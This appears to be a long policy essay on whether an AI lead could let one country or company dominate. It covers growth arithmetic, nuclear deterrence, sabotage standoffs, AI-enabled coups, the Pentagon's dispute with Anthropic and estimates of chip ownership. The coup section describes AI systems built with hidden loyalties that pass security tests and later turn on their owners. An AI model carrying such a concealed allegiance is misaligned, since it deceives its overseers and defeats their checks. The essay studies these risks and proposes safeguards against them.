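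| Growth rate that both countries eventually reach | Leader's size relative to a rival 14 years behind | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10% | 3.8 times | 79% |
| 20% | 13 times | 93% |
| 30% | 39 times | 98% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 times | 99% |

Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% a year would therefore open a wide gap but would not leave one country with 99% of the total. Davidson thinks much faster growth is plausible, because AI workers and physical infrastructure might both double in weeks near the limits of technology. The table also assumes that the rival never makes up any of the 14 years.

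### Trade and the need for half of world output

The equation treats each country as if it didn't trade. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc would pull ahead, rather than the largest country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, the countries that produce the other 75% could keep trading with one another and outgrow it.

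The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely walk away from talks. Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter could reach half through separate deals, because everyone would know that it would shrink towards irrelevance if the talks failed. Once past half, it would have the stronger bargaining position and could insist on terms that preserved its lead.

An alliance might already qualify. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, a very thin majority. Without Australia's 1.5%, the total would be 49%.

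AI would have to raise a single country's share of world output enormously for it to pass half. Davidson uses the industrial revolution as a guide, when Britain's share rose eightfold. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. An eightfold increase in that ratio would give it eight units for every three, or 73% of the total, which Davidson rounds to about 70%. The same calculation for China, which starts at one for every four, gives two thirds.

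According to a footnote, Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and these dates weaken the comparison. The economic historian Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) puts the share at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820, 9.0% in 1870 and 8.2% in 1913. The eightfold rise took about four centuries, and the share had more than doubled by 1700, before the rise of factories. Between 1700 and 1870 it roughly tripled. A rise of that size would take the United States to about 51% and China to about 44%, so the United States would only just reach the threshold and China would miss it. Maddison warns that the figures before 1820 involve a lot of conjecture.

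It would be unprecedented for one country to produce more than half of world output. In Maddison's table, which starts in the year 1, no country has more than about a third. India had 32.9% in the year 1, and China had the same share in 1820. Britain had less than a tenth at its industrial peak and 3.2% by 2001, after many other countries had industrialised.

### Doing without other countries

Even a country with most of the world's output would struggle to stop trading, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. If the United States lost access to ASML, it would have to rediscover much of what that company knows.

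Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leading country would keep its share of world output and could then outgrow everyone else. The loss would hurt less if economies were growing fast by then. Regaining the lost output would take about 37 years at 3% annual growth, but only 19 months if output doubled every year. Davidson thinks a determined government might accept the loss, or might avoid the shock by reducing trade gradually.

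The example only works if both sides lose about equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output. If the break cut its output to a third of what it was, and everyone else's to half, the two sides would end up equal. A leader that relied on foreign chipmaking could easily lose more than the others, unless the countries that make the chips joined its bloc.

### The copying of technology

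Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that countries that fall behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods by copying. The Chinese developer of the AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even the performance graph it published made similar systems easier to build.

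Full automation could strengthen this tendency. If American companies had the best AI, they would have a vast supply of mental work to sell, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would still be abroad. Workers in Germany might follow instructions from American AI to build robots with German machines. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there.

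To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made both the buyer and the seller richer. Davidson thinks that would take exceptional coordination and would offend many Americans' belief in free trade and in helping other democracies. He thinks it might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended today's export controls on chips to shut out authoritarian countries. He does not know how well either would work, and the record of the existing chip controls is the best available evidence. China could lead a similar bloc if it came out ahead in AI.

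One reader commenting on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leader progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and a copied product would be obsolete before it was finished. The reader, who called the scenario *AI 2027* their own "extremely unconfident best guess", thought even a country as small as Israel might then outgrow the world.

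Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, possibly from the leader's own companies, and that copying a finished product is easier than inventing one. He conceded that AI six months out of date might be too weak for the job. But he thought a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could instead wait six months and deal with whoever was in second place. He also thought foreign governments could tax whatever the leader's companies made in their countries. The commenter's case depends heavily on the hundredfold speed, because six months is a short lead at ordinary speeds.

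### The danger of setting a precedent

Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc, and countries in an alliance might reason the same way.

Davidson thinks this objection is weaker than the one about copying. A single country's government can stop half its economy from breaking away, and the members of an alliance of democracies might trust that no equally powerful cause would divide them later. AI might also help the members make promises they could not break.

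One reader doubted that governments would hold their countries together so easily. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, they would have little reason to share the gains with everyone else, and a government that relied on a poor population might be unable to force them to. Davidson's model treats the winning country as one unit and does not estimate how many of its citizens would benefit.

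### Unclaimed resources in space

A lead that comes from better technology should eventually disappear, because the others catch up once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do. Davidson thinks the leader could avoid this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might raise its output a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

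This would not necessarily make the leader's share larger. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if its rivals understood what was at stake. To increase its share, the first country to arrive would need some way to keep the others out, and Davidson leaves open whether it could. But even if every country claimed resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 90% of world output at the time could keep a 90% share for good.

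Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that a larger economy does not enable a country to dominate others that have nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He replied in the forum discussion that a country that controlled nearly everything beyond the Earth would still control the long-run future, and that its technology might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence. His first point gives up some of the original claim, because a country that cannot dictate to North Korea does not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

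### A single company

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but he still finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. Once AI did nearly all mental work, the company would control nearly all of that work.

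The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. Nobody could buy that much, so the company would have to build machines that built more machines, and do so before a rival caught up. If it began with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion.

The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. Doubling every two months would turn the company's $1 trillion into about $23 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year for the period just after AI matches people, and at that rate the company would end up with only $1.7 trillion.

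Davidson later decided that his calculation had started too early, because the company might first go through a period in which AI rapidly improved its own software, and might have far more capable AI by the time it needed the machines. In his replies to readers, he suggested that the most plausible version had about $250 billion of capital, a six-month lead, and doubling times that started at about a month and got shorter. Doubling every month for six months would bring the company's capital to $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion, it would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson would still bet against the company, though with less confidence. A company would be better than a country at refusing deals that helped its rivals, but its own government would have strong reasons to step in.

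### Whether growth would accelerate that much

All these scenarios need growth far beyond anything on record. Davidson himself notes that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate much, even if AI can do everything people do.

Standard growth models predict explosive growth from AI, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which defines it as growth of more than 30% a year. In these models, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and the extra researchers also find new ideas that raise output further. Given an estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find in the United States, the models imply that doubling every input would eventually multiply output by about 2.5. No country can double its number of workers at will today, but one could if it had AI that could replace them.

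This gives superexponential growth, but growth accelerates more slowly than in Davidson's equation. There the growth rate is proportional to output, whereas here it is proportional to output to the power of 0.32. If the economies of 30 and 20 followed this rule, and the larger again started at 10% a year, its lead after nine years would be 1.7 to 1 rather than 6 to 1. It would take about 26 years to reach 6 to 1.

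Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without new ideas. If the hardware and electricity to replace one worker cost $15,000, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add AI workers quickly enough to grow that fast. But the growth rate would be steady, so it would not widen the gap between countries that had all reached it. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

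Davidson's earlier report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021), considered the same 30% threshold. The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed it and thought such growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rates rose about tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones answered that the ratio depends entirely on the starting rate, which was close to zero for most of history, and that the historical record shows an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%.

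Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. Spending comes to be dominated by things people still want and cannot easily get more of, and this holds back growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming has become so productive that its share of the American economy has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, and further improvements in farming barely affect the total. Computing power has improved by more than 30% a year without speeding up the economy. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

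Jones and Davidson disagreed about how tight such bottlenecks are. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks and nothing else changed. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple in the same scenario. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, s, which here is between tasks rather than between capital and labour. Output rises by a factor of 2^(s/(1−s)). Davidson's value of two thirds gives a factor of 4, while Jones's factor of 1.5 requires an elasticity of about 0.37.

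If the United States got the whole benefit before any other country got any, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 57% on Davidson's figure, but only to 33% on Jones's. Even the larger gain would be a one-time increase in output, equal to about five years of growth at 30% a year. Its growth could keep accelerating only if it automated the remaining tasks too.

Jones also expected resistance from people whose skills and assets would lose their value, such as doctors, pilots and airline owners. Davidson accepted that this could delay automation considerably. But he thought that if even one region allowed full automation, its output would explode, and the others would have to follow or fall behind.

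Part of Jones's case looks weaker now. He saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general mental work, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. His point about experiments has held up better. If an AI's theories could only be tested with a bigger particle collider, everyone would have to wait for the collider. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development.

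*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that fully automating AI research could make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months, if no other bottleneck appeared. But better AI does not automatically produce more houses or electricity. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a single essential physical task that machines cannot do is enough to keep people in production, even with unlimited compute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that AI's acceleration would be temporary, because each generation of AI needs some time to build the next. Growth would settle at a very high but steady rate, and if whole economies did the same, the gaps between them would stop widening.

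By the end of the exchange, Jones allowed that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained 30% growth. A decade could be enough for one country to outgrow the rest. If the United States grew at 30% for ten years while everyone else grew at 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 77%. If the others began growing at 30% five years after it did, its share would be about 52%. If they began after two years, its share would be 35%, and the rest of the world could still outgrow it.

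## How a lead in AI could become military or political control

Winter-Levy argued, against Davidson, that a country can be many times richer than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to give it orders. A lead in AI could change that if it produced weapons that made the rival's nuclear arsenal useless. Within a country, rulers could use AI to replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse their orders.

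### From better research to better weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a military argument that other strategists have since responded to. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. The first country to complete one might have superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, while its rivals still had something like today's models.

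Recursive self-improvement could be fast because AI labour grows much faster than human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as effective every year, and refinements after training added roughly another factor of three. Together, these gains multiply to about 40-fold a year. If AI did the research, the research workforce would grow at something closer to that rate until chips, electricity or slow experiments held it back.

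If a recursion made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. They argue that AI has advanced in fairly small steps, that China is only about six months behind the United States, and that China could probably steal the leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small gap now is a poor guide to the gap after a recursion. That is true, but the size of the later gap is still unknown.

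In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that five years of extra research would not immediately produce an equivalent gain in weapons. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and the people who build and use it must settle thousands of small disagreements. Fearon also sees limits to what AI could do for military planning. No computer can predict a general's route if he chooses it by flipping a coin in private, and each war is a one-off event that gives planners no test data.

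A research lead in AI would probably show up first in cyberweapons, because they need no factories. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could both find flaws and patch them, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same model therefore also helps defenders. A seven-month jump is impressive, but far from enough to disarm another country.

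### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

To dominate a nuclear-armed country, the leader in AI would have to defeat its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In March 2026 Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there are broadly three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that made retaliation hopeless.

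Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern designs are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide with one another. AI might locate them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which can move around and hide under bridges or in tunnels.

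The attacker would have to find all of these weapons at the same moment. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 separately hidden weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 100, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

This calculation assumes that the chance of disabling each weapon is independent, but an attack on the command network might disable many at once. Fearon answers that the defender can physically disconnect such networks from the outside world. He says he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them, though he suspects that a world with such an AI would have worse problems. Nobody could test a national missile shield under realistic conditions, and an attacker could deliver nuclear weapons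 by other means.

Many countermeasures take time to build, and a country far behind in AI might not have that time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then prepare a disarming strike faster than its rivals could respond. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change her conclusion. But the leading country would still have to build a great deal of hardware without alarming anyone, and a decoy can cost much less than the sensor it fools.

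A temporary weakness would not necessarily lead to an attack either. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, many of which had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Yet the United States did not attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe without question an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

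Fearon and Winter-Levy make a good case that AI is unlikely to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, at least if progress is slow enough for others to react. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and even their threats of nuclear retaliation are believable mainly when their own territory or regime is at stake. Even if the leading country in AI could never disarm Russia or China, it might still be able to dictate to many other countries, which would greatly concentrate power.

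### Sabotage by rivals

Other governments might act before they know whether their deterrents would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to superintelligence, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage because their data centres are large, expensive and hard to put underground because of the heat they produce, and because many AI companies have poor security.

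MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, escalate in steps, and eventually verify what is happening in one another's data centres. They argue that governments will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not they adopt these measures, and that the measures would make sabotage less likely to start a war.

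Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so China might not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that countries will struggle to tell how advanced their rivals' AI is. A country whose data centre was attacked could also rebuild it or move the work elsewhere.

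Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line. They say that in most projections it takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has tested them by shutting down the power grid. But China would risk the same response if it sabotaged an American AI project with a cyberattack, so its threat to do so might not be believable.

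Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, found a problem that better monitoring would not solve. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. If sabotage works 80% of the time, carrying on leaves a 20% chance of success, while giving in leaves none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project down, because the country would have to spend heavily on protecting it. They also expect governments to back down for fear of what might follow. That may be right, but then the fear of war would be the main deterrent.

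Superintelligence would be worth risking a war over only if it threatened a country's survival. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the main reason for sabotage largely disappears. But leaders may not agree with him, and a country could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that governments act on what they believe about a technology.

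### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

Every ruler needs people to guard the palace, arrest opponents and collect taxes, and these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. Sometimes one person's objection is enough, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded his submarine's captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

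Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power. They worry about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and they identify three risk factors:

1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed nobody else, and would then need no human supporters.
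2. **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could build a hidden allegiance into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few senior people in a company or government might have sole use of AI that was far better than any person at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gain power until a coup became feasible.

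*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards to prevent any small group from secretly controlling the most capable systems. Companies would set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several institutions. Governments would adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

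Sharing advanced AI widely also carries risks. Fearon worries less about great powers than about individuals and small groups, who might use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust through propaganda. A model that only five people can use is dangerous because of what those five might do, but making it available to everyone could be worse. Giving access to courts, legislatures and rival agencies would be a compromise, if they could keep the model secure.

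A scenario can show that nothing obvious prevents a series of events, but not how likely they are. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. A coup using openly loyal AI would require far more automation than any army has now, since people still have to build, transport and repair drones. Parliaments and the public could also see those people being replaced, and might object in time. Secretly loyal AI might give no such warning, which is a good reason to start checking for it early.

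### Disagreement about the main danger

People who share Amodei's view that the Chinese Communist Party is the main danger can see American leadership in AI as protection, and perhaps as an opportunity. Wildeford and Delaney note that if the United States accepted a standoff like MAIM, it would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the race itself is the crisis. He says competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the researchers Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to reach a similar conclusion, finding that a race to superintelligence would increase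 the risk of a great-power war, a loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, argues almost the opposite. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness would probably help, but speed would leave governments less time to decide in a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the last century happening ten times faster, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made in 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one the government eventually made.

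The American and Chinese governments could also become dangerous to their own citizens. If AI really could do almost anything, Fearon writes, no form of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. A government that had automated enough of its army, police and administration could concentrate power this way even without a lead over the other country. China's government has fewer legal limits to overcome, but a US lead in AI would not protect Americans from a coup at home.

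Some strategists want to make winning the race less important. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the arrival of very advanced AI, whoever gets it first. The country would protect its AI industry from attack and prepare to counter its adversaries' new weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

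### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and political control comes from China and is now fairly old. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with news reports of unrest during the 2010s. After unrest, local police bought more of the technology. To test whether it worked, the researchers looked at weather that usually makes protests more likely, and found that it led to less unrest in places that had previously bought more facial recognition. The companies that won police contracts also later developed more software, including products for private customers.

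Using the weather makes the study more convincing than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras, because local officials can't choose the weather. But places that bought more cameras may also have policed more heavily in other ways. The government in the study was also already autocratic and had plenty of police, and facial recognition helped those officers identify people but did not replace them.

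A 2023 follow-up by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, above all in years of domestic unrest. In the 2010s a camera system could recognise a protester's face, but current language models can read millions of people's messages and summarise what each of them thinks. The older study therefore probably understates what a government could do now, though it can't be used to estimate by how much.

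### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace leaves less time for anyone with doubts to reach someone who could stop a strike. People may still have checked the targets, since many can review them at the same time.

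One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

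The war shows that a military will use AI to choose targets on a large scale, and that the company supplying the AI may not know how its product contributed to a particular attack. American forces were already far stronger than Iran's, so the war isn't evidence that AI gave the United States an advantage it would otherwise have lacked. As far as anyone has reported, people still approved the strikes.

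The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around machines that need fewer people. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a new command that would bring the military's drone programmes together and is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A single command could make drones easier for civilians to oversee, or it could put a large automated force under a few officers. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives a reason to decide who can give these machines orders, and who can countermand those orders, before the force grows.

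### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Similar uses would let a government do without human police and soldiers. Michael says Anthropic's restrictions are much broader and cover battlefield management and weapons development.

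The military already depended on Claude. It reportedly used the model in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it stop its contractors from using Claude. Officials usually reserve that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

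Courts have split over the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of them as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The judges also cited Claude's reported refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

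Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the judges interpreted a law aimed at hostile foreigners so broadly that it could cover any government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

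*AI-Enabled Coups* would partly support both sides. Anthropic's limits might stop a government from using AI to replace people who would refuse to spy on or shoot at their fellow citizens. But voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that can change the military's AI to prevent abuse could also change it for worse reasons. Buying from several suppliers would reduce any one company's power over the armed forces. It would also make it easier for the government to replace a supplier that insisted on limits, so the limits would last only if other companies insisted on them too or Congress wrote them into law.

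## Measurements of who owns AI chips, models and supply chains

A government can spread its AI contracts among several suppliers only if several exist. Those suppliers depend on chips, data centres and raw materials that usually belong to someone else. The number of serious competitors varies along this supply chain, from a dozen in some parts to one in others.

### Compute in the United States and China

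Most public estimates of compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips companies have sold and where they went. To add up different kinds of chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so 100 of them count as 76. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, which can make a chip less useful than its top speed suggests. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

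In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips had ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Customs records make chips hard to track because chips often cross borders inside other products. The think tank AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that about $50 billion of America's net chip imports arrive this way, more than the $40 billion that it imports as chips. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

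*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It added up the performance of individual supercomputers in a dataset, whereas the customs estimate tries to cover every AI chip, so the two should not match. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese supercomputer data as a lower bound because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure. Adding the missing Chinese machines would raise the 15%, so their absence cannot explain why the newer figure for China is lower. Some of the fall is probably real, since Chinese companies' share of ownership has also declined, but the two figures can't show how much.

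A chip's location is also a poor guide to who owns or uses it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips belong to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Since May 2026 Anthropic has had the right to use all of them. Both companies are American, so the national totals are the same whether chips are counted by owner or by user. But a Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, and those chips would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

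This is why estimates of China's share vary so widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute, which would explain more than half of the difference between 5% and the customs figure of 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

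| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own | just over 5% | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Chips that ended up in China | about 10% | Chips rented abroad |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use | about 14%, if the world total is 20 million | Nothing in principle, but much of it is guesswork |

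ChinaTalk published two estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the needs of Chinese models, and both came to roughly 2.8 million. Even though the two estimates agree, the newsletter is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. The part accessed remotely may also shrink, because the US government put tight limits on China's access to overseas data centres in November 2026, according to Miller's *The chip war's next battleground*.

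China looks much closer to the United States when measured by electricity. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), citing the analysts SemiAnalysis, puts data-centre capacity at 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of 2.3 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. But China has too few chips to fill its data centres, though it has land and power to spare, and most of that capacity cannot be running AI chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, needs 170 megawatts for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 24 gigawatts would run more than 11 million, about four times ChinaTalk's estimate.

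### The largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how outsiders can estimate the compute inside a building without entering it. Analysts use satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it can remove, and from that, roughly how much electricity the chips can use. They then work out how many chips that electricity would run, given the chip models available to Huawei. According to Xataka, the analysts checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators.

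Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 7% as much compute but uses 18% as much power, so the American site gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt.

The comparison makes China look weaker than it is. Horinger is not the largest Chinese site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be using has 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is 11% of Colossus 2, and the campus could triple in size by the third quarter of 2027. A very large site helps a company train a single very capable model, but models can answer users' questions just as well from many smaller sites. Rankings of sites also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

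### Owners and users of compute

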